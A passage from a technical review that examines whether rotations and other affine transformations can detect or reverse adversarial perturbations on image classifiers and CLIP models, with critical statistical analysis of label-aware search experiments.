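In *Image Transformation can make Neural Networks more robust against Adversarial Examples*, Dang and Matsui (2019) attacked LeNet-5, a small convolutional network that classifies the handwritten digits of MNIST. They pushed ten images of a 1 towards "8" and ten images of a 6 towards "9". Each attack made 20 FGSM steps of 0.01, so no pixel value changed by more than 0.2. They then rotated the attacked images by up to 90 degrees and recorded the network's confidence in each digit, as percentages that sum to 100.

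In the main example, the network originally recognised a 1 with 99.9% confidence. The attack cut this to 0.22% and raised confidence in "8" to 97.1%. Rotating the attacked image by 39 degrees raised confidence in "1" to 99.3% and cut "8" to 0.2%. Rotating an attacked 6 by 28 degrees raised confidence in "6" from 0.21% to 100%.

For the ten 1s, Dang and Matsui list the best angle for each image, and these angles range from 10 to 38 degrees. At its best angle, nine of the ten images reached at least 90% confidence in "1". The last image had 92.0% before the attack and reached only 48.7%, at 10 degrees. (With ten classes, 48.7% could still be the highest confidence, but it could also lose to another digit with 50%.)

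Picking the angle with the most confidence in "1" requires knowing that the digit is a 1. The results therefore come from a small search that used known labels, and they show that a correcting angle exists for about twenty images of two digits. A defender would have to choose an angle, say 25 degrees, before seeing the image, and Dang and Matsui don't report how many images any fixed angle corrects. Digits are also an awkward test case for large rotations because rotating a digit can change its correct label, as when a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

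### Labels that change without becoming correct

*Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019) reports a larger experiment with much smaller rotations. Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues trained a 34-layer convolutional network to recognise 15 kinds of maritime object, such as submarines, lighthouses and container ships. The dataset had about 11,000 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, and the network reached 93% accuracy on validation images. They then made FGSM versions of 1,000 clean photographs with a step of 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels out of 255.

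For each photograph, they recorded the label that the network gave before the transformation and measured how far the confidence in that label moved afterwards. The averages, in percentage points, were:

| Smallest transformation tried | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 0.5 degrees | 0.48 | 32.9 |
| Shear by 1 degree | 1.44 | 31.9 |
| First step of shrinking | 1.32 | 31.4 |
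| First step of shifting | 2.33 | 37.3 |

The half-degree rotation moved a quarter of the attacked images by less than 6 points and another quarter by more than 58.

A half-degree rotation moves the corners of a 224-pixel image by about 1.4 pixels and most of the image by less than one. Resampling still blurs the whole image, so the experiment can't separate the effect of moving the perturbation from the effect of blurring it.

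The network's predictions on clean images are stable partly because Mekala and colleagues trained it on randomly transformed photographs. This made it insensitive to small movements of ordinary ships. The results suggest that this insensitivity did not extend to attacked ships, and an affine correction depends on that difference.

Many of the 1,000 attacked images may not have fooled the network before they were rotated. Mekala and colleagues don't mention discarding failed attacks, and their main experiment used a step only a fifth as large as the 0.05 that lowered accuracy by roughly half on a separate set of 1,162 images. If the network still labelled an attacked image correctly, a large drop in confidence would mean that the rotation had weakened a correct answer.

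Even for successful attacks, the instability measure captures only the drop in confidence in the network's initial prediction, not whether the new label is correct. In the illustrated example, a half-degree rotation cut confidence in "submarine" from about 73% to about 13%, and the label changed to "carrier ship". The measure would record the same 60-point drop whether or not the photograph showed a carrier ship.

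### Detectors built on instability

Instability is enough for a detector, which only has to decide whether an image has been attacked. Mekala and colleagues used 60 increasing amounts of each transformation, which for rotation meant steps of half a degree up to 30 degrees. At each amount, they computed the mean $M$ and standard deviation $S$ of the confidence shift for clean training images. The detector flags a new image if its shift exceeds

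$$M + 1.5\,S$$

for at least one of the 60 amounts. For the half-degree rotation, the figures for the 1,000 clean images give a threshold of about 3.7 points, which at least three quarters of the attacked images exceeded.

On 2,000 unseen images, the rotation detector caught 79.3% of attacked images and passed 97% of clean ones. Shear caught 90%, shrinking 85.3% and shifting 93.7%, and all three passed 100% of clean images. These perfect scores are surprising because, in the set of 1,000 clean images, a one-degree shear moved at least one image by 27 points, while the threshold from the same set would be under 6. The shear detector would have flagged that image at the first of its 60 tests, so one would expect at least a few false alarms on new images.

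In *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Image Transformation* (2018), Tian, Yang and Cai had already built a detector that learns the pattern of instability from examples. They attacked small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the Carlini–Wagner attack, using a random wrong label as the target for each image. Raising the attack's $\kappa$ setting increases the margin by which the wrong label's score exceeds the others, which pushes the image further past the decision boundary.

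As Tian and colleagues rotated the images, the share of attacked images that kept the attacker's label fell much faster than the share of clean images that kept the correct one. The fall was steepest at $\kappa = 0$, where the attack stops just past the decision boundary. This supports Li and colleagues' assumption that closeness to the boundary makes adversarial images vulnerable to transformations, at least for this attack. Tian and colleagues call the share that keeps the attacker's label "accuracy", so a falling curve means that the attack is failing, but doesn't show which label replaces the attacker's. They give one example of each of the ten digits returning to its correct label after a transformation, but don't report how often this happens. They note that detecting adversarial images is easier than recovering their correct labels.

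Their detector makes 45 versions of each image by combining nine shifts (none, or one or two pixels in each of four directions) with five rotations (0, ±15 and ±30 degrees for MNIST, and 0, ±25 and ±50 degrees for CIFAR-10). The classifier gives ten scores for each version, and a small neural network uses all 450 scores to decide whether the image is adversarial. They trained and tested it only on clean images that the classifier classified correctly and attacks that had succeeded, which avoids the ambiguity in the maritime experiment.

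The detector caught nearly 99% of Carlini–Wagner images when the attacker didn't know about it. A version trained only on Carlini–Wagner images also caught between 96.7% and 99.9% of images from FGSM and its iterated form. When Tian and colleagues designed the attack to evade the detector, it caught almost nothing. Randomly varying each rotation by up to 5 degrees raised detection to around 70%, but detection fell back to zero if the attacker knew which angles the detector would draw. On MNIST at $\kappa = 0$, the perturbations designed to evade the detector were about 31% larger than those that ignored it (2.55 against 1.94 in Euclidean length). Sensitivity to rotation is therefore a feature of perturbations that weren't designed to survive rotation, and an attacker can remove it by making the perturbation moderately larger.

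Mekala and colleagues cite the 70% figure as earlier work and say their own best result, 96.85%, was also against "white box attacks". But their attacker knew the classifier but nothing about the detector, so their result is comparable to the figure near 99% from Tian and colleagues rather than the 70% figure.

### One random map on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The baseline in the 2021 paper by Li and colleagues comes closest to the experiment described at the start of this section. They applied one random affine map to each image, without using its label, and measured how often a 56-layer convolutional network then classified it correctly. They tested clean images and eight static attacks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the map. I-FGSM is the iterated form of FGSM. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner both search for a perturbation just large enough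 to change the predicted label.

| Images | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.5 | 37.0 | 71.1 | 22.4 |
| FGSM | 21.0 | 25.2 | 9.4 | 10.3 |
| I-FGSM | 0.0 | 18.1 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| PGD-10 | 0.0 | 23.4 | 0.1 | 8.8 |
| PGD-100 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| DeepFool | 5.1 | 37.1 | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3.7 | 31.1 | 3.1 | 16.2 |
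| stAdv | 0.4 | 32.9 | 0.7 | 17.4 |
| ADef | 4.3 | 33.7 | 9.9 | 17.9 |

Under PGD-10, one random map raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0 to 23.4% and brings accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 8.8%. Random guessing is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1% of the time on CIFAR-100. Luck could explain part of the CIFAR-10 result, but the CIFAR-100 accuracy is too high to be luck, so random maps do restore some labels.

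The same map lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 93.5% to 37.0%, a loss of 56.5 points, while it raises accuracy on PGD-10 images by 23.4 points. Applying it to every incoming image would therefore raise overall accuracy only if more than 71% of the images were attacked.

Comparing attacked images with clean images under the same random map also indicates how much of the attack's effect is left. If the map made the perturbation harmless, attacked images would be classified as accurately as these mapped clean images, at about 37%. DeepFool images reach 37.1%, so nearly all their remaining errors seem to come from the map. Carlini–Wagner images reach 84% of the mapped clean images' accuracy, PGD-10 images 63% and I-FGSM images only 49%. Again, attacks that stop near the decision boundary are more fragile than attacks that keep increasing the loss. The stAdv and ADef attacks deform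 the image, and their images reach about 90% of that accuracy. A random affine map is very unlikely to undo such a deformation, so the correct labels presumably return because the deformation no longer lines up with the classifier's weights.

If random maps returned attacked images to the clean distribution, the classifier would get about 93.5% of them right, as it does with untransformed clean images. It gets between 18% and 37% right, so a random map does not return them. Accuracy on clean images also falls sharply under these maps, so the maps move even clean images out of the clean distribution.

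This result applies to random maps, and a well-chosen map could do better. Li and colleagues also varied rotation, translation and scaling separately, and report that clean and attacked images can both be classified correctly at certain magnitudes. They then argue for drawing maps until one works.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

All of these experiments used convolutional networks, most of them small. More recent work often uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One of its networks turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and another does the same for captions such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP's output is the caption whose embedding is closest in direction to the image's. The image network is often a vision transformer, which divides the image into square patches and processes them together.

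Vision transformers are sensitive to shifts in clean images too. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports ImageNet tests with shifts chosen to cause errors. A plain vision transformer lost more accuracy than the other added baselines when the shift moved part of the picture out of view, but it was surprisingly robust to shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, tested how rotation affects attacked images on a CLIP vision transformer. A PGD-10 attack with a limit of 4/255 cut the model's average accuracy over 13 datasets from 62.6% to 0.1%. They made five versions of each image, one mirrored and four rotated by ±15 and ±30 degrees, and compared their embeddings with that of the untransformed image. The five embeddings of an attacked image all shifted in nearly the same direction, while those of a clean image shifted in scattered directions. How closely the shifts agreed separated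 attacked from clean images almost perfectly, so the pattern that Tian and colleagues found in small networks also appears in a much larger model. *TTP* (2025) reports nearly 100% detection on CLIP with a related method, which adds a border to the image and measures how the embedding changes.

Su and Balogh then used the shared direction to correct the prediction. When the five shifts agree, their method moves the attacked image's embedding in that direction, far past those of the transformed versions. The printed formula has the opposite sign, but only this direction fits their account of recovery. Average accuracy under the static attack rose to 80.9%, while clean accuracy fell slightly, to 60.2%. A rival method that averages predictions over flipped and cropped versions, without extrapolating, reached only 8.6%. The transformed images therefore seem to move towards the right answer more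 often than they reach it. The 80.9% comes from extrapolating from all five versions together, so a single rotation could do far worse.

The kind of transformation matters. On five datasets, the method reached 76.6% with its mirrored and rotated versions, but only 2.7% when Su and Balogh replaced them with changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Random noise can also disrupt these attacks. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) added it to images before a larger CLIP model classified them. Weak noise barely helped, but stronger noise substantially raised accuracy on attacked images, with only a gradual loss on clean ones.

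Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *AGC*, compared many transformations on three CLIP vision transformers under PGD with 100 steps. For each transformation, they measured whether moving the attacked image's embedding towards that of its transformed version would favour the true caption over its closest rival. Random perspective changes did best, but they are not affine because they can make parallel lines converge. The other top performers were rotation, mirroring and three kinds of cropping, which are all affine apart from what they cut off.

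Mirroring involves no interpolation, so any misclassification it corrects is due to moving the perturbation. Most photographs also look about as natural when mirrored, so even when mirroring restores the correct label, it brings the image hardly any closer to the clean distribution.

The strongest CLIP results also show that a restored label can come from the attack itself. On CIFAR-10, CLIP correctly labels 85.1% of clean images, but 91.8% of attacked images with the correction by Su and Balogh. The gap is even wider on a set of satellite images with the method by Li, Xue and colleagues, which also moves the embedding past the transformed versions. With the smallest of their three transformers, accuracy is 93.4% on attacked images and 30.0% on clean ones.

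Su and Balogh explain this by how untargeted attacks work. PGD uses the true label to compute which way to push, so the perturbation points away from the true class, and reversing it reveals that class. They tested the explanation on six datasets, where their method averaged about 81% accuracy under the standard attack. Accuracy rose to 88.7% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to half the full brightness range, even though a change that large can obscure the image. It fell to 54.1% when the attack stopped as soon as the predicted label changed, and to 35.4% under a targeted attack, which doesn't use the true label.

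This is an extreme case of label restoration. If the correction had returned the attacked embeddings to the distribution of clean embeddings, CLIP would classify them about as accurately as it classifies clean images. An accuracy well above the clean level rules this out, just as one well below it would.

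## Searches that know the correct label

A single random affine map corrects only 23.4% of PGD-10 images on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues then sampled up to 1,000 maps for each image and checked every result against the true label. Their theorem can't show that corrective transformations exist, so their claim that they do depends mostly on this search.

### The existence experiment

Li and colleagues ran the search on three sets of CIFAR-10 images: PGD-10 images, stAdv images and clean ones. For each image, they

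1. drew a random affine map and applied it,
2. classified the result, and
3. stopped if the label was correct, or drew another map if it wasn't.

Each search was limited to 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 maps per image. An image counts as correct if any of those maps produced the true label.

Limited to one map, the search is the same as the single-map baseline, which sharply lowers clean accuracy. As the limit rises, accuracy increases on all three sets until the classifier "finally performs very well without damage to the clean data". Li and colleagues conclude that at least one corrective map exists but is hard to find.

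Accuracy on clean images drops early only because the search starts with a random transformation. If it had started with the untransformed image, clean accuracy could not have fallen below 93.5%.

There is a good case for their conclusion. An existence claim needs only one example per image. If a 17-degree rotation makes the classifier label an attacked image of a cat "cat", then a corrective transformation exists for that image, even if it took 900 tries to find. The search also works on both PGD-10, which adds noise, and stAdv, which bends the image, so a defence based on affine maps might not need to know which attack was used. The search also gives an upper limit on how well any method can do by picking one map per image from the same family. If that limit were low, there would be little point in training a network to pick the map.

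This is all correct, but the search would produce similar curves if the maps changed the classifier's answers at random and the true label eventually came up.

### What a guesser would score

Replace the classifier with a fair ten-sided die, with one label on each side. The chance that the true label comes up within $k$ rolls is

$$1 - 0.9^k,$$

which is 65% for 10 rolls and 99.997% for 100. The table compares this with a search that succeeds on each map at the measured single-map rate, with every try independent of the others.

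| Maximum number of maps | Die, 10 labels | PGD-10, if independent | stAdv, if independent | Die, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 23.4% | 32.9% | 1% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 93.0% | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When a search tries 100 or 1,000 maps, a high score on CIFAR-10 is no evidence that the maps help recover the true label in particular, because rolling the die that many times also gives a high score. A search limited to 10 maps could still distinguish the effect of the maps from chance. CIFAR-100 would have been a better choice for this experiment, since 100 rolls of the die score only 63% there.

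The 93% for 10 maps is an upper bound, because images differ in difficulty. Let $p$ be the share of maps that correct a particular image. The maps are independent draws, so the chance that all $k$ of them fail on that image is $(1-p)^k$. The share of images that the search corrects is therefore

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right] \leq 1 - \left(1 - \mathbb{E}[p]\right)^k,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. The inequality holds because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$ (this is Jensen's inequality). In the extreme case, every map corrects 23.4% of the images and no map corrects the rest, and the search stays at 23.4% forever.

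In a milder case, half the images have $p = 5\%$ and the other half have $p = 41.8\%$, so the average is again 23.4%. Ten maps would then correct about 70% of the images, barely more than the die. A hundred maps would correct 99.7%, so the top of the curve also doesn't show how rare the corrections are. An image that 40% of maps correct is a very different problem for a defender from one that a single map in 500 corrects, but the search counts both as successes.

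Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, ran a similar search and did report a guesser's score. They made 324 versions of each picture by resizing it to 36 scales and cropping it at nine positions, and counted the picture as correct if any version got the right label. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, rose from 75.8% to 96.8% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their guesser scored 32.4%, as expected from 324 different guesses. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, such a guesser would need at most ten tries. They also selected the 36 most useful versions, which gave an accuracy of 94.5%, compared with 3.6% for the guesser. They used the labels to choose those 36, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 91 points.

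The search raised accuracy by 21 points on images that nobody had attacked. A search that uses the correct label can therefore raise accuracy without undoing any attack.

Taesiri and colleagues also tried ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers. ResNet-50's score rose from 0.2% to 66.7%, which would look like a large recovery if the pictures were adversarial. But the guesser scores 100%, because it never repeats a label and ImageNet-A has only 200 classes. The network did worse because it kept making the same mistakes on the same pictures.

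### The same search for a wrong label

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) ran the opposite search in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, looking for rotations and shifts that make the classifier mislabel clean images. For CIFAR-10, they allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction. Their grid had 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 775 combinations.

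They also tested the worst of 10 random maps, and a gradient search that adjusts the angle and shift over 200 steps to raise the loss. The table gives the standard networks' remaining accuracy in per cent. The row for independent tries is the single-map accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random map | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
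| Worst of 10, if independent | 55.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Worst of 10, measured | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Full grid of 775 | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly every clean image has a map within this modest range that gives it a wrong label. The usual interpretation of this grid result is that the classifier is unstable under rotation, not that the maps move clean cats into the distribution of dogs or ships. The same instability could explain why a map restores the label "cat" to an attacked cat, so the corrected label doesn't show that the image has returned to the distribution of clean cats.

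Engstrom and colleagues accept any of nine wrong labels, while Li and colleagues need one particular label, so their searches aren't exact opposites. On each try, a random label would pass the first test 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time.

Losing part of the picture doesn't explain the errors. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a black margin around each image, so that nothing left the frame, and trained the network on images with the same margin. The grid search still cut accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6%.

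Barbany Mayor extended the search to shear and scaling and tested it on a small MNIST network. Taking the worst of 10 random maps for each digit reduced accuracy to 27.2% with only rotation and shifts, and to 0.16% with all six affine parameters. With the worst of 100 six-parameter maps, accuracy fell to 0%, meaning that for every clean test digit, at least one map caused the network to mislabel it.

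### How much ten tries are worth

On CIFAR-10, 20.1% of images survived all ten random maps, whereas 0.7% would have if every image had the same 60.9% chance of surviving each map. An image that survives one map is therefore more likely than average to survive the next. Because Engstrom and colleagues drew the maps at random, this correlation comes entirely from differences between images, with some robust to most maps and others failing on many.

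One way to express the gap is to ask how many independent tries would leave 20.1%. The answer is

$$\frac{\ln 0.201}{\ln 0.609} \approx 3.2,$$

so ten maps did the work of about three. On ImageNet, they did the work of fewer than two.

If the same discount applied to the PGD-10 images of Li and colleagues, ten maps would correct about 58% of them, not 93%, and the die would do better. This is only an illustration. Attacked images may differ from one another less than clean ones do, and Li and colleagues seem to have used more drastic maps, since one map left only 37.0% of clean images correct. But it shows that a classifier can do better than the die on the first try and worse over ten. A similar reversal occurred on ImageNet-A with more tries. ResNet-50 did better than the guesser with 36 selected versions of each picture (55.7% against 18%) but worse with all 324.

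Engstrom and colleagues also plotted how many images are misclassified under a given share of the maps in the grid. Most images are misclassified under only a few maps, but a significant minority are misclassified under at least a fifth of them. A similar plot for attacked images, counting the maps that restore the correct label, would be more useful than the existence curve because it would show how many images a defender could expect to correct without much searching.

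Engstrom and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the full grid from 2.8% to 58.9% by training it on randomly rotated and shifted images. Training on the worst of 10 random rotations and shifts at each step raised it to about 70%. Such training may also make corrections rarer.

### Scattered angles and failed gradients

For 50 random images from each dataset, Engstrom and colleagues marked which rotation angles fooled the classifier. These angles fall in separate ranges. The classifier may misclassify an image at 8 degrees, classify it correctly at 12 and misclassify it again at 15, so one fooling angle gives limited information about its neighbours.

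This makes gradient search weak. On CIFAR-10, 200 gradient steps left 62.7% accuracy, slightly more than a single random map did. Engstrom and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss, which has many low peaks as a function of rotation and shift. A search that only climbs stops at the nearest peak. The same kind of search reliably finds high-loss images in pixel attacks, apparently because adjusting thousands of pixel values gives it a way past most low peaks. With only three parameters, there may be no such way.

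In Barbany Mayor's tests, a local search lowered accuracy less than uniform sampling, even with ten times as many tries. The search tries a random map near the most damaging one so far, keeps the new map if it is more damaging, and adjusts its step size as it goes. On the standard MNIST network, it left 37.6% accuracy after 10 tries and 37.9% after 100, compared with 27.2% for 10 maps drawn uniformly. Barbany Mayor suggests that sampling around a centre misses the most damaging maps, which usually lie near the limits of the allowed range.

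A search for a correction minimises the loss that these attacks maximise. If the loss is as jagged around attacked images as around clean ones, descending from the untransformed image will often end in a shallow local minimum where the classifier's label is still wrong. Trying many scattered transformations would work better, but the defender would need the true label to know when to stop. A method that predicts the angle would also have to be precise, because an error of a few degrees could produce a wrong label. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss only around clean images, so the jaggedness around attacked ones is an extrapolation, though it fits the remark by Li and colleagues that corrective transformations are difficult to find.

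### The missing control

Running the same search on each attacked cat for all nine wrong labels, such as "ship" and "frog", would settle most of this and would take little compute. If at least one of 1,000 maps produces "cat" for 99% of the attacked cats and "ship" for 97%, the search succeeds because the classifier is unstable. If the figure for "ship" is only 15%, the maps do favour the correct label. Li and colleagues don't report such a test.

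Their single-map results allow a rough version of this comparison. After one random map, 23.4% of PGD-10 images get the true label. The other 76.6% are spread over nine wrong labels, an average of 8.5% each, so the true label is nearly three times as likely as the average wrong one. On CIFAR-100, the true label gets 8.8% and the average wrong label 0.9%, a ratio of almost ten. This is decent evidence that an attacked image still carries information about its true class and that moving the image sometimes lets the classifier use it. The evidence weakens as more maps are tried, because a wrong label with an 8.5% chance per map would appear at least once in 100 independent tries more than 99.9% of the time.

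The average also doesn't show how often the attacker's label appears. That label probably accounts for more than an equal share of the 76.6%, and if it is more common than the true label, even a majority vote over many maps would return it.

The experiment closest to the full control is in *Strike (with) a Pose*, where Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 three-dimensional models, mostly vehicles, in random positions and orientations and classified the renders with Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet. The pose has six parameters, as an affine map does, but turning a solid object can expose its underside, which no affine map of a photograph can do.

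For the median object, the network was right on only 3.1% of poses. Across all 30 objects, the random poses produced 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Counting only errors made with at least 70% confidence, the median object still received 240 different wrong labels. Someone who searched these poses for a particular wrong label would often have found it, even though the images contained no adversarial perturbation. Small affine maps surely produce fewer labels than free rotation in 3D, but CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong labels for each image.

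### Do newer networks still change their answers?

The CIFAR-10 networks in these experiments are small and old. If modern networks hardly ever changed their predictions under small movements of the image, the concern that the search succeeds by luck would apply mainly to the original experiment.

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that an imperceptible change could fool older networks about 30% of the time. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested much larger models by cutting a 224-pixel window out of a 256-pixel ImageNet picture and moving the window by whole pixels. This shift needs no interpolation and leaves no black border. They used only pictures in which the object stays inside every window.

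| Network | Label survives one random 1-pixel shift | Survives every shift up to 1 pixel | Survives every shift up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 69.8% |
| open-CLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.2% |

DINOv2 and open-CLIP were trained on up to billions of images, yet shifting an image by one pixel still changes some of their predicted labels. Labels change far less often than the figure of about 40% in the paper's abstract, which counts how often a one-pixel shift changes which other image of the same class the network ranks as most similar.

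For DINOv2, 84% of images keep their label under every shift up to 9 pixels, so a search restricted to small shifts would usually find no second label for a clean image. Success on attacked images would therefore be much stronger evidence of restoration than it is on a CIFAR-10 network that the grid can fool on nearly every image. Shifman and Weiss tested only shifts, so rotations might still change the label.

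*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, on shifted and rotated pictures. The shifts moved each picture sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, wrapping the columns pushed off one side around to the other. The rotations were 30 degrees in either direction. GPT-4o (May 2024 version) changed its answer on 8% of shifted pictures, and on 19% of pictures for at least one of the eight shifts. If the shifts had been independent, the second figure would have been 49%, so these tries are also strongly correlated. GPT-4o changed its answer on 8% of rotated pictures, and on 15% of pictures for at least one of the two rotations. Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as unstable. Some of the changes under rotation are legitimate, because the right answer to "is the squirrel climbing up?" can depend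 on the angle.

The weakness persisted in 2026. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that simple geometric changes flip a notable share of the answers of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested leading open and closed models on handwriting, sketches and other pictures with little recognisable content, and found that performance collapsed under basic transformations, with rotation consistently the hardest. These models do best when a picture is rich in familiar content, so a rotated photograph of a cat is probably much easier for them than a rotated character from an unfamiliar script.

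## Networks trained to choose the correction

A defender can't use a search that stops at the correct label, because the defender doesn't know the label. Li and colleagues therefore trained a network that takes an attacked image and outputs one affine map, without a label or trial and error. They call it a "defense transformer" because it transforms images, not because it uses the attention-based transformers behind language models. The title of the 2023 journal version uses "transformations" instead.

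### How a network outputs a rotation

A spatial transformer network (STN) outputs the map. Jaderberg and colleagues designed it for pictures of objects at varying angles, sizes and positions. Its localisation network takes the picture and outputs the six affine parameters, which a grid generator and a sampler then use to resample the picture.

Nobody needs to tell the localisation network which rotation is right, because it learns from the classification loss. Let $V_i$ be a value in the new picture, $u_i$ its horizontal coordinate and $u'_i$ the horizontal coordinate of its matching position in the old picture. The gradient for the parameter $a_1$, which multiplies $u_i$, is

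$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_1} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial V_i}\, \frac{\partial V_i}{\partial u'_i}\, u_i.$$

The middle factor is the difference between the old pixels just to the right and just to the left of the sampled position. The gradient therefore combines how the loss changes with each new pixel and how that pixel changes when the sampled position shifts slightly sideways. Adding an affine STN to a convolutional network cut its error on randomly rotated handwritten digits from 1.2% to 0.7%. The STN could correct the tilt in those digits, but an attacked photograph of a cat is usually upright already.

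This gradient uses only the few old pixels around each sampled position, so it can't predict the effect of a much larger rotation. Engstrom and colleagues found that following such gradients for one image at a time worked poorly for finding harmful rotations. Training an STN averages them over thousands of images, which may help it get past dips in the loss that are specific to one image. But Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, call STNs notoriously difficult to train, since six unconstrained parameters allow maps that collapse the image into a line. Their own STN, for insect and medical images, predicts rotation, scale, shear and shift separately and keeps each within a fixed range. Li and colleagues' network predicts the six matrix entries directly.

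### The U-Net in front

Li and colleagues considered the STN too shallow to learn a correction for every image, so they put a U-Net in front of it. A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks a picture in stages and then enlarges it, with links that carry fine detail from each shrinking stage to the enlarging stages. They took the architecture from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017). That paper's denoiser, HGD, is also the main defense they compare with their own.

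In HGD, the U-Net outputs a correction for every pixel value, and a shortcut adds it to the input picture. Li and colleagues also describe a shortcut and write that their U-Net serves to "perturb adversarial examples in a proper position". On that description, the whole procedure is

$$\mathcal{T}_w(\tilde{x}) = T\left(\tilde{x} + r(\tilde{x})\right),$$

where $r(\tilde{x})$ is the U-Net's correction, $T$ is the affine map that the STN predicts, and $w$ stands for the weights of both. (Their printed formula computes the matrix from $\tilde{x}$ and omits the U-Net, so it doesn't settle exactly how the two parts connect.)

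Once the STN has chosen $T$, resampling is linear, and the output is $Tx + T(\delta + r(\tilde{x}))$. If the U-Net outputs $-\delta$, it removes the perturbation before the affine map is applied. An affine map can't do this with its six parameters, but the U-Net outputs 3,072 values for a CIFAR-10 image, enough to cancel any perturbation. A high score for the combined network is therefore weak evidence that affine maps can restore adversarial images.

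### What the training rewards

Training starts from an ordinary classifier, whose weights stay frozen. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues attacked the training images with FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. They left out stAdv and ADef because HGD isn't suited to training on deformed images. They then passed the attacked images through the U-Net, the STN and the classifier, and adjusted the U-Net and the STN to minimise

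$$\frac{1}{mn} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} L\left(h(\mathcal{T}_w(\tilde{x}_i^{(j)})),\, y_i\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of images in a batch and $m$ is the number of attacks. The last term penalises large weights. In a test with a larger classifier, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 80.4% as $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 1, so they set it to 0 everywhere else. That leaves only the classification loss on attacked images, so clean images don't appear even as inputs.

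HGD's loss does use the clean original. For a denoised image $\hat{x}$, it is

$$\|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1,$$

where $f_l$ is the output of a late layer of the classifier. HGD therefore learns to make the attacked image look like the original to the classifier, while the defense transformer learns only to produce the right label. Of the two, HGD has the training target that is closer to "pulling back" an image.

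Liao and colleagues first trained networks to bring attacked images closer to the original pixels. In their ImageNet test with perturbations of up to 16 brightness levels, attacked images had an average distance of 0.0437 from their originals, and the classifier got 14.4% of them right. A U-Net cut the distance to 0.0164, but accuracy fell to 13.8%. A plain autoencoder, which lacks the U-Net's links for fine detail, only cut the distance to 0.0360 but raised accuracy to 36.7%. With perturbations of up to 4 levels, the autoencoder doubled the distance and still raised accuracy from 14.5% to 51.4%. Reducing the pixel distance was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for raising accuracy. Liao and colleagues attribute the U-Net's failure to the classifier, whose layers progressively amplify the remaining noise.

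### Accuracy against static attacks

The table gives Li and colleagues' results for ResNet-56, in per cent. Every attack ignored the defence.

| Images | CIFAR-10, HGD | CIFAR-10, defense transformer | CIFAR-100, HGD | CIFAR-100, defense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.2 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 67.2 |
| FGSM | 90.2 | 92.3 | 59.7 | 75.5 |
| I-FGSM | 87.8 | 90.0 | 46.6 | 63.5 |
| PGD-10 | 89.3 | 91.1 | 57.0 | 67.3 |
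| PGD-100 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 58.6 | 66.6 |
| DeepFool | 90.2 | 90.5 | 61.2 | 66.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 90.2 | 90.4 | 65.0 | 65.3 |
| stAdv | 44.7 | 85.6 | 25.9 | 59.0 |
| ADef | 82.6 | 86.9 | 55.7 | 61.8 |

The defense transformer does very well against static attacks. It corrects 91.1% of PGD-10 images on CIFAR-10, nearly four times as many as a single random map, and lowers accuracy on clean images by about three points. Its lead over HGD on CIFAR-10 is at most about two points for attacks that add noise, but 41 points for stAdv, which neither method was trained on.

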